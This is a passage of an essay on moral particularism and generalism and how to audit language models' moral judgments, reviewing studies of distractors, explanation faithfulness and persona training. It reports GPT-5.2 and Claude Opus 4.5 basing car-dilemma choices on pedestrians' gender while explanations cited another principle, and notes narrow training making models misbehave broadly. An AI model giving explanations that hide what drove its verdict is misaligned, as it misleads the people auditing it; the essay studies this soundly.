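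Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not always respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the original dilemmas, where a match means that both leaned towards breaking the rule, both leaned towards keeping it, or both were close to evenly split. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched them on only 35%. But when the emotional description was added, OpenHermes was better at shifting on the same dilemmas as people, with a rank correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the ranking of individual models is weak evidence. It still seems right to warn that an audit that only checks verdicts on fixed cases cannot detect a model that gives the same answers as people but responds differently to new facts.

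The main measure in this study is again an average. Political scientists call it an average marginal component effect, the average change in people's choices when one feature changes. An average of 10 points could mean 10 points in every dilemma, or 30 points in a third of them and nothing in the rest. Breaking the results down by rule shows some of this variation. Averaged across models, the consequentialist change raised rule-breaking by 13.9 points for the rule against disabling anyone and by 0.4 points for the rule against cheating.

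Reversals were unlikely because all three changes strengthen the case for breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer also made only one change at a time, which they acknowledge prevents them from studying how the changes interact. For example, the gang's future crimes might matter less to someone whose own family is being held. Testing this would require a fourth version of the dilemma that includes both changes.

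The models in this study chose between two actions and did not have to give reasons. The results therefore show that the family affected their choices, but not how it did so or whether a model would have mentioned it. The family might have strengthened the reason to save the hostages, as one of Dancy's intensifiers would, or added a separate duty to relatives.

### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

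A model can respond to a relevant fact only if it identifies that fact, and most test cases make this easy by including only relevant facts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with people, first on standard cases and then on harder ones. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 people per experiment then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

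In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published datasets, every model did at least as well as people on all five tasks. GPT-4o had an estimated chance of about 58% of beating the human answer at finding relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language, and placed the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer at finding features fell from about 53% in the first experiment to about 41% in the second. Gemini and DeepSeek also did significantly worse than people at this task in the second experiment, while the other three models did about as well. No model was significantly worse than people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

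The two experiments used different cases, so something other than the buried facts may have made the second set harder. The standard was also demanding, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. In the second experiment they added professional philosophers, who did no better than other people. The models are also now old. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* found that models picked out much the same features after researchers padded the cases, which suggests that the weakness may not be general.

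For the weighting task, each model divided 100 points among the features it had listed. Unlike a tally of mentions, the points show how much weight the model gives each feature, such as 80 points to one and 5 to another. But the points are all positive, so they don't show which side a feature supports. The model also reports these weights itself, and they may differ from what influences its verdicts.

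In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested models by putting short stories or pictures that should make no difference in front of moral cases. In one unpleasant story, you are waiting at a train station when a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve. The dilemma follows, introduced by the word "Later". Most of the models were small, with three or four billion parameters, but the researchers also tested GPT-4.1.

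In clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant stories lowered the small Llama 3.2 model's average probability of choosing the right action from 96% to 66%, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 100% to 98.6%. But when GPT-4.1 judged other people's behaviour in everyday situations, unpleasant stories raised its average probability of answering "It's wrong" from 55% to 87%. Reasoning before answering didn't substantially reduce the effect in the one small model that the researchers tested this way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that explicit deliberation makes moral verdicts only a little more stable.

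Shaw and colleagues also had the models judge 250 posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts and explain their verdicts. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would clear the poster from 44% to 62%. A classifier scored the explanations for five broad moral foundations, such as care and fairness, and the average scores typically moved by less than 2%. An auditor who compared only these scores would have missed a large change in the model's verdicts, because the scores record whether an explanation mentions fairness but not whom it favours.

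Some holists might object that even a drunk at a station could be morally relevant. With this kind of worry in mind, Shaw and colleagues left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They did not test people on the same stories and cases, so we don't know whether people's judgments would have shifted less.

Irrelevant changes are also useful for measuring noise. Both this study and Sauter and Schirmer's tested GPT-4.1 on ambiguous dilemmas from the same dataset. Unrelated stories moved GPT-4.1's answer to a dilemma by 10 or 11 points on average, about as much as the relevant changes moved most models. But the stories moved its answers in both directions, so its average over all the dilemmas changed by less than 2 points. A 10-point shift is therefore good evidence that a model is responding to the context if it is an average over a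 hundred dilemmas, but not if it comes from a single dilemma.

### Whether the stated reason moves the verdict

An operative reason is a consideration that affects the verdict, whether or not the judge mentions it. Kasat and colleagues warn that a model's justification can be fluent without being causally connected to its answer. An auditor can check for a connection by deleting or changing the consideration and seeing whether the answer changes.

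In *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it preferred the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

To make this into a general test, Matton and colleagues have a second language model rewrite each question so that one concept changes and the rest stays the same. They define the effect of a concept C as

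effect(C) = average over new values c′ of D_KL(answers when C is c′ ‖ original answers)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and increases as they become more different. The researchers also measure how often the model's explanations cite each concept as an influence. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the two quantities correlate, so a faithful model often cites concepts with large effects and seldom cites those with none.

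The divergence doesn't show whether approval rose or fell. The effect is about 0.08 whether deleting a concept moves approval from 50% to 70% or from 50% to 30%. An auditor who wants to know whether the concept counts for or against approval has to record the direction separately.

To get by with fewer answers, Matton and colleagues also start by assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though the direction may differ from question to question. Enough data can override this starting estimate. Ross held nearly the reverse about duties, since he thought their direction was fixed and their weight varied.

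Deleting a feature from a case doesn't show whether it is a reason or an enabler. Suppose Omar freely promised to help his neighbour move house, and 80% of a model's answers are that he should help. The figure is 20% if he promised under threat or didn't promise. Removing either the promise or the freedom therefore lowers it by 60 points. Testing all four versions doesn't help, because each feature makes a difference only when the other is present. The model's verdicts fit both Dancy's view that the freedom is an enabler and the atomist's view that it is part of the reason.

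A deletion test can therefore be unfair to an ordinary explanation. If the model writes "because he promised", it doesn't mention that the promise was made freely. People usually leave that out too, but because it has an effect of 60 points, the omission lowers the model's faithfulness score.

Deletion can also miss reasons that a judge relies on. For example, a con man lies to a widow and takes her savings. A judge would still call his conduct wrong if he had taken the money without lying, and might well call it wrong if he had lied but taken nothing. Each deletion leaves the verdict unchanged, although the judge relies on both the lie and the theft. The auditor would find this out only by deleting both.

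### Whether an explanation helps anyone predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise tests that change one concept at a time because such tests can't show whether an explanation captures how concepts interact. They took pairs of similar cases from existing datasets, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the first model's answer to one case and guesses its answer to the other. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the proportion of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

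gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped the predictor, with gains of 11% to 37%. But the gain was smallest on the moral cases, dilemmas about self-driving cars, where it averaged 6.0%. A gain of that size would raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to about 81%.

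Much of the benefit remained when the researchers substituted an explanation from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The gain for the Claude models fell from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the drop was about 2 to 4 points for every family of models. This is evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions, though apparently not much.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of the car dilemmas, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

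A holist could say that GPT-5.2 treats the pedestrians' gender as a modifier of the reason against swerving. That may be accurate, but it doesn't excuse the explanation for leaving gender out. A reader who sees "because he promised" already knows that a threat might matter, so leaving out that he promised freely does little harm. Hardly anyone would guess that a principle about not taking active measures applies only when the people in the road are men. Mayne and colleagues' test rightly treats the two omissions differently, because only the second misleads the predictor.

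### Marking schemes for single cases

Changing a case can show that a consideration matters to a judge, but not whether the judge handled it well. *MOREBENCH* addresses this by giving each of its 1,000 scenarios its own marking scheme. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria per scenario and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental to a response) to +3 (critically important). A criterion about honesty can have a weight of +3 in one scenario and +1 in another, or not appear at all, so the scoring doesn't require honesty to matter equally in every case.

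A negative weight marks a fault in the response, such as harmful advice, so the signs of these weights don't show whether a consideration counts for or against an act. The researchers wanted the schemes to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion, and they checked this by having experts argue well for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, not a significant difference. Two judges who reach opposite conclusions could therefore both score highly. This is reasonable in a test of competence, but an auditor can't use the score to tell whether a model agrees with people.

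The benchmark's "logical process" criteria are the most relevant to the debate about holism because they require a response to explain how the considerations in a case interact. A model that has only listed "promise" and "threat" should fail a criterion that requires it to explain how the threat affects the promise. These criteria make up about a quarter of the total. The 14 models, all from 2025, satisfied about 48% of them on average in their written reasoning, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% for the larger Qwen3 model. The models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice.

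However, the graders see only what a model has written. A model could explain correctly that a threat cancels a promise and then give the same verdict with or without the threat. An auditor would expose this by combining a marking scheme with changed versions of the case. The experts could state in advance how a good answer should differ between the versions, and the auditor could check both the explanation and the verdict.

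### A sketch of a better audit

Such an audit could start with 50 cases, each built around one consideration and one suspected modifier. The auditor would write four versions of each case, with the consideration and the modifier each present or absent, and a fifth with an irrelevant change to measure noise. If 30 people judged each of the 250 texts and each person judged 25, all from different cases, the audit would need 300 people. The model would answer each text 30 times, in separate conversations and with varied wording. The auditor should choose the modifiers and record the expected results before looking at any answers.

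On the form, the judge would give a verdict and then list the considerations that bear on it, marking whether each one counts in favour, counts against, or has no force in this case. The form needs a "no force" option because a blank could also mean that the judge never thought of the promise. In a separate field, the judge would note whether anything in the case strengthens, weakens, cancels or reverses the consideration. Judges who think of "he promised freely" as one reason could write it that way, and the auditor would group it with the other answers that mention both the promise and the freedom.

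Here is how constructed results for Omar's case might look:

| Version | People: he should help | Model: he should help | People's usual entry for the promise | Model's usual entry for the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise, no threat | 30% | 30% | None | None |
| Promise, no threat | 85% | 85% | In favour | In favour |
| Threat, no promise | 25% | 25% | None | None |
| Promise under threat | 35% | 75% | No force | In favour |

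Without a threat, the promise raises the figure by 55 points for both people and the model. Under threat, it raises the figure by 10 points for people and 50 for the model. An audit of only free promises would have shown perfect agreement and missed that people and the model disagree about how a threat affects a promise. The entries on the form match the verdicts. If the model had written "no force" in the last row while still saying 75% of the time that Omar should help, the auditor would have grounds to doubt that its stated reasons produced its verdicts.

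The auditor would also calculate item-level overlap from the signed entries and compare the model's overlap with people to people's overlap with each other, because people in Machidon and colleagues' audit often chose different principles from one another.

Thirty answers per version are too few to say much about any one case, since the margin of error for an interaction would be about 30 points. If ten of the cases involved promises and threats, the auditor could combine them and reduce the margin to about 10 points. But the combined figure is accurate for each case only if threats affect all ten promises in roughly the same way, and a threat to hurt a dog and a threat to tell an embarrassing story may have different effects. The auditor can check whether the ten results differ by more than chance would explain, and if they do, should report them separately and collect more answers for each.

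## Predicting a model's judgments in new cases without fixed principles

An auditor may test a model on ten promises made under threat, but the model will go on to judge thousands of other cases. Random sampling can support a conclusion about those cases without any assumption about reasons. Suppose an auditor draws 500 cases at random from 100,000 moral questions that users have asked, and the model's verdict matches a human panel's on 440 of them. The match rate for all 100,000 is then very probably between 85% and 91%. This would be true even if radical particularists were right that each question must be judged entirely on its own.

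But the sample doesn't show which of the remaining questions the model and the panel would disagree about, and its results apply only to that collection of questions. Machidon and colleagues picked their scenarios by hand rather than sampling them randomly. To predict how a model will judge a new kind of case, an auditor needs a pattern in its judgments that extends to that case. Some generalists argue that moral judgment must have such a pattern because otherwise nobody could have learned to make moral judgments.

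### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith begin *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) with someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges the act right, but returns to the first judgment after learning that many more lives were lost as a result. Each change of mind responds to a new descriptive fact.

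Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue from how people learn moral words. Children hear people call a limited number of acts right or wrong, and then apply the words to new acts. If a teacher drew numbers in a lottery and called the winning ones "blue", pupils could memorize fifty examples and still have no idea whether the next number was blue. Since people can apply "right" and "wrong" to new acts, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that right acts must have something in common that learners can recognize and that can be described in non-moral terms.

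They argue against the thesis that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. They also object that this thesis conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu replies that the objection is less compelling than it looks, but does not claim to show that shapeless particularism is true.

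According to the argument about learning against particularism, we learn moral concepts from instances, and only a generalist can accept the similarities that the instances must have. Dancy argues in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that this inference is unsound. The example of cruelty may show why. Mocking a stammer, deliberately forgetting a birthday and telling someone the truth at the worst possible moment have little in common physically. Someone who understands cruelty can see the similarity and recognise it in a new case, but might be unable to state it without using the word "cruel" or something close to it.

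A generalist can accept this and still expect to find a common feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who knew which acts were cruel might discover a feature they share, even if the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include one. To rule that out, a particularist has to show that no such feature exists, which is much harder than showing that the meaning doesn't include one.

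A pattern can also exist without helping a learner. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a complete description of a right act and the world around it would fit only right acts. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, explains that such a description isn't a principle because it would include irrelevant facts, such as that the act took place east of Hollywood, and might be too complex for a human to think about.

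A language model is a finite program that computes how likely each answer is for any text it receives, so its parameters, often billions of them, completely describe how it judges. But nobody can read those parameters and predict how the model will judge a broken promise. An auditor can therefore assume that the model's judgments follow a pattern, but not that anyone can state the pattern briefly enough to use.

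### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy once suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn right from wrong without rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini explored this suggestion in the 2000s using simple recurrent networks, tiny by today's standards, which take in a case one element at a time. He trained them on short cases of killing or letting die, with each act labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The cases included who did what to whom and either a motive, such as self-defence, or a consequence. The networks could then classify new combinations of these elements, although nobody had given them a rule.

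This seems to support Dancy, but Guarini analysed how the networks arranged the cases internally and argued that contributory standards, such as that killing counts against an act, were useful for understanding this arrangement. Guarini also doubted that Dancy's particularism could explain degrees of similarity. People who argue by analogy often say that one case is more like a second than a third, which suggests that they compare the cases along several dimensions. For Guarini, contributory standards are attempts to put those dimensions into words. They also have to be "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for someone to take in.

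A particularist could reply that a standard may summarise a network's behaviour well even if the network doesn't use it. The cases also contained only a few kinds of element, so a short description was likely to fit. Guarini's networks did show that a system can sort new moral cases without explicit rules, which chatbots now do on a far larger scale. An auditor can still use Guarini's method, proposing a standard and checking how well it describes the system's judgments.

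### Competence as a skill

Many particularists think of moral competence as a skill. Dancy described it in 1993 as a "contentless ability" to tell what matters when it matters. The usual comparison is to riding a bicycle, though good people also reason about what to do, which cyclists rarely do.

Others compare moral judgment to perception. John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, held that a virtuous person sees situations in a distinctive way and doesn't apply universal principles to them. But people also judge acts they can't see because the acts are only being considered or are made up, as in every audit scenario. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, also finds the perceptual metaphor problematic, because it can turn moral knowledge into a collection of separate observations. It would then be hard to explain how making one judgment could prepare anyone to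 make the next.

Particularists say that past cases help by showing which features can matter and what sort of difference they can make, and that a generalisation such as "pain is bad" reminds us of this. Väyrynen worries that this information is too weak, because it leaves open which way any new case will go.

The worry is serious for someone who has to work out the right answer from reminders alone. It matters less to an auditor, who can test a skill without knowing how it works. If a mother has always told her identical twins apart, we can rely on her without knowing how she does it. But we can't predict when she will fail, even from a long record of correct answers. If she goes by a slight difference in their voices, for example, she may get it wrong when one of them has a cold.

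### Practical wisdom and the length of the list

McKeever and Ridge argue that moral competence requires more structure than this. Schroeder's *A Matter of Principle* (2007) sets out their argument in two stages. First, people reach justified moral conclusions from limited descriptions of a situation, which McKeever and Ridge think is possible only if there are true hedged principles. Second, they hold that people with practical wisdom can judge correctly in new circumstances if they have all the facts. To do so, such people would have to check every possible reason and everything that might defeat it. Nobody could check an endless list, so there must be a finite and fairly small number of reasons and defeaters.

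Schroeder isn't convinced by either stage. Someone who has seen a hundred white swans and no others may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, and it is far from clear that this requires a true hedged principle about swans. As for practical wisdom, a particularist can believe in moral knowledge and still deny that anyone could judge correctly in every completely new situation.

Schroeder's most damaging objection is that McKeever and Ridge don't apply the same reasoning to evidence. They allow that anything can be evidence for anything, and that just about anything can undermine that evidence. Yet I can know that my bicycle is in the shed without going through a list of ways I might be wrong, such as that a neighbour has borrowed it or that I am remembering yesterday. If people can know ordinary facts without going through such a list, it is hard to see why moral knowledge would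 require one.

Väyrynen adds that McKeever and Ridge still have to explain why the limits of human knowledge should limit how complex moral facts are. Some moral facts may be too complicated for us to grasp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics see practical wisdom as a skill that applies widely but can fail in completely new circumstances.

Even a short list of ten considerations and ten modifiers, each either present or absent, produces 2²⁰ (1,048,576) versions of a case. An auditor could instead test each consideration with each modifier, which takes only 400 versions, four for each of the 100 pairs. But an auditor who stops there has to assume that no third feature, such as the threat being obviously a joke, changes the result.

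### Hooker's two farmers

Hooker thinks people couldn't rely on a particularist. In *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000), he imagines a farmer, Patty, who asks you to help get her crop in now and promises to help with yours next month. Each of you will go bankrupt without the other's help. No court can make Patty keep her word, and she has no reputation to lose. You know only that she is strongly committed to morality and consistently lives by her particularism.

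Patty thinks that any fact might change whether her promise counts. Gerry, another farmer, offers the same deal. He believes that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless someone coerced or deceived the promiser into making it, or it was a promise to do something immoral. He would still break his promise to you if a relative's life were in enough danger. The exact threshold isn't clear, but a one-in-a-million risk wouldn't be enough and an even chance would. Hooker concludes that you should make the deal with Gerry.

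Hooker's argument doesn't assume that Patty would act wrongly. Someone who never broke a promise would be even more predictable than Gerry, and Hooker thinks such a person would sometimes act wrongly. Similarly, a model that condemned every lie, including lies to murderers, would be very easy to predict, but its judgments could still be wrong. Hooker thinks part of the point of a shared morality is to let people trust strangers, so if particularism and Ross's view were equally plausible in other respects, Gerry's greater predictability would count heavily in favour of Ross's view. He accepts that some particularists will reject this premise about the point of morality.

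Dancy replies, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. Hooker has particularist friends whose promises are as dependable as anyone could want, but he suggests that they may not really live by the theory they profess. He may be right, but most reliable people, whatever their theory, don't consult a principle before they turn up to help with a harvest, and their friends trust them because of how they have behaved before. Patty seems alarming partly because Hooker's example leaves out how she has behaved before. She would also seem less alarming if she treated promises as default reasons.

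Most generalists now accept exceptions to principles and a role for judgment. According to the encyclopedia, they must therefore also show that hedged principles combined with judgment make people more predictable than judgment alone does. Gerry's short list of exceptions makes this look easier than it is.

Hooker's suggestion about the friends applies to models too. A developer may publish the principles it wants a model to follow, which makes the model look like Gerry, but the model may not follow them. An auditor can test this, because a model can answer more questions in a day than a neighbour could in a lifetime. However, the answers come from one version of the model and may not predict its judgments after further training.

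### Upbringing and training on human text

People also trust strangers, partly because most of us had a broadly similar upbringing. Someone who ignored promises made on a Tuesday would have gotten into trouble for it long before adulthood, so if a stranger responds sensibly to a few promises, we expect them to respond sensibly to others.

It is disputed whether training on human text justifies similar trust in a model. One argument in favour is that the text contains an enormous number of promises that people kept, broke, regretted and excused. On one hypothesis, the persona selection model, a language model learns from this text to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them. If that character is decent, the model might treat an unfamiliar promise much as a decent person would.

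But the text also contains swindlers, and later training can bring those out instead. In some of the experiments that support the hypothesis, training on a narrow task made models misbehave in many unrelated ways. A model also hasn't grown up among people who stopped trusting it when it let them down. Its mistakes can be hard to foresee, too. GPT-5.2, for example, relied on the pedestrians' gender without saying so.

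### Whether an ethical persona carries over

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested how far ethical training extends beyond the cases it covers. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without regard for safety. More than 90% of its responses on the safety tests were unsafe. They then trained copies of this model, each to follow one of four written constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, Kantian deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth, called Subordinate, told the model to defer to human authority.

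Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half about being helpful and half about safety. For the "broad" models, the safety examples covered many topics, such as weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. For each "narrow" model, they were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts, and the researchers removed examples that overlapped with a topic they were holding back for testing.

The narrow training, which used only harassment cases, carried over well. Even the worst narrow model gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. But the ranking of the constitutions changed, with the virtue-ethics model safest overall among the broad models and the consequentialist model safest among the narrow ones. On misinformation, the consequentialist model did as well as the deontological and virtue-ethics models when all three were trained broadly, but worse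 than both when they were trained narrowly. An auditor who tests models only on the kinds of case they trained on could therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

Refusing to help a harasser doesn't reveal much about a model's ethical outlook, since all the theories recommend it. So Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they would say each of 360 statements, such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". They gave each constitution up to four points for how its models' scores on their own theory compared with their scores on the other theories, and up to four more for how they compared with the other models' scores on that theory. The narrow deontological and virtue-ethics models scored 8 out of 8, the consequentialist ones 7, and the Subordinate ones 5.

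Random rankings would score 5 on average, so the Subordinate result is no evidence of a distinct persona. The virtue-ethics result is also weaker than it looks, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The clearest evidence comes from the consequentialist and deontological models. Training on consequentialist answers made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and training on deontological answers did the reverse.

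This is good evidence that something about an ethical outlook can spread from a narrow set of examples, but weaker evidence about how a model will use a given reason. Another model wrote the training answers using a constitution, so they presumably contained some of the theory's vocabulary, and a model could learn that vocabulary and agree with statements that use it. A model's agreement that one has a duty to follow moral rules also doesn't show whether it would count a promise made under threat. Giving the same models the four versions of Omar's case would test that directly.

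An auditor can copy the most useful part of this design by holding back a whole kind of case. In an invented example, an auditor studies a model's judgments about promises between friends and uses them to predict its verdicts on promises at work. The predictions are right for 88% of new cases about friends but only 70% of cases about work, where always predicting the verdict "wrong" would have been right 66% of the time. The auditor found a real pattern in the cases about friends, but it barely helps predict verdicts about work. The auditor would have missed this by testing only new cases about friends.

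### Competent judges as the standard

All of these predictions concern what a model will say. Someone who wants to know whether it will judge *well* needs a standard, and a particularist won't accept a list of principles as one. On Dancy's view, people justify a choice by laying out how they see the situation, with its important features in the right places. Competent judges could instead assess a model's rationale as this kind of account of a single case.

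For example, an auditor could draw 200 new cases at random from users' questions. Each judge would write down a verdict and reasons before seeing anyone else's, so that a fluent rationale couldn't sway them. The judge would then read two unlabelled rationales of similar length, one by another judge and one by the model, and say whether each left out anything important, counted a consideration for the wrong side, or missed something that cancelled a consideration. If judges accepted 80% of one another's rationales and 78% of the model's, the model would be doing about as well as the judges. If they accepted only 55% of the model's, the auditor could use their comments to see where it went wrong.

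This comparison doesn't assume that a promise counts the same way in any two cases. Random sampling lets the auditor extend the acceptance rate to the rest of the users' questions, and the judges consider each case in its own context. When the judges disagree, the auditor should report the split, because a majority of three has little authority.

Choosing the judges is harder, because the auditor can't select people for getting the right answers without already knowing the answers. Credentials may not help much, since professional philosophers did no better than other people in Kilov and colleagues' experiment. The auditor could check whether judges give the same answer when they see a reworded case a month later, and whether they change their minds when someone points out a fact they had missed. These are signs of competence but don't prove it. A consistently bigoted judge, for example,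 would pass the first check.

Evidence from other fields also counts against relying on expert judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the research comparing rules with experts finds that the rules do better. But moral judgments, unlike medical predictions, have no later outcome to be checked against. The auditor could still fit a simple rule to the judges' past verdicts and test whether it predicts a judge's next verdict better than a fellow judge does. If it does, the auditor could use it to search millions of the model's answers for those that probably differ from what the judges would say, and send those to the judges. The auditor should also send them a random sample, because the rule will miss cases where it makes the same mistake as the model.
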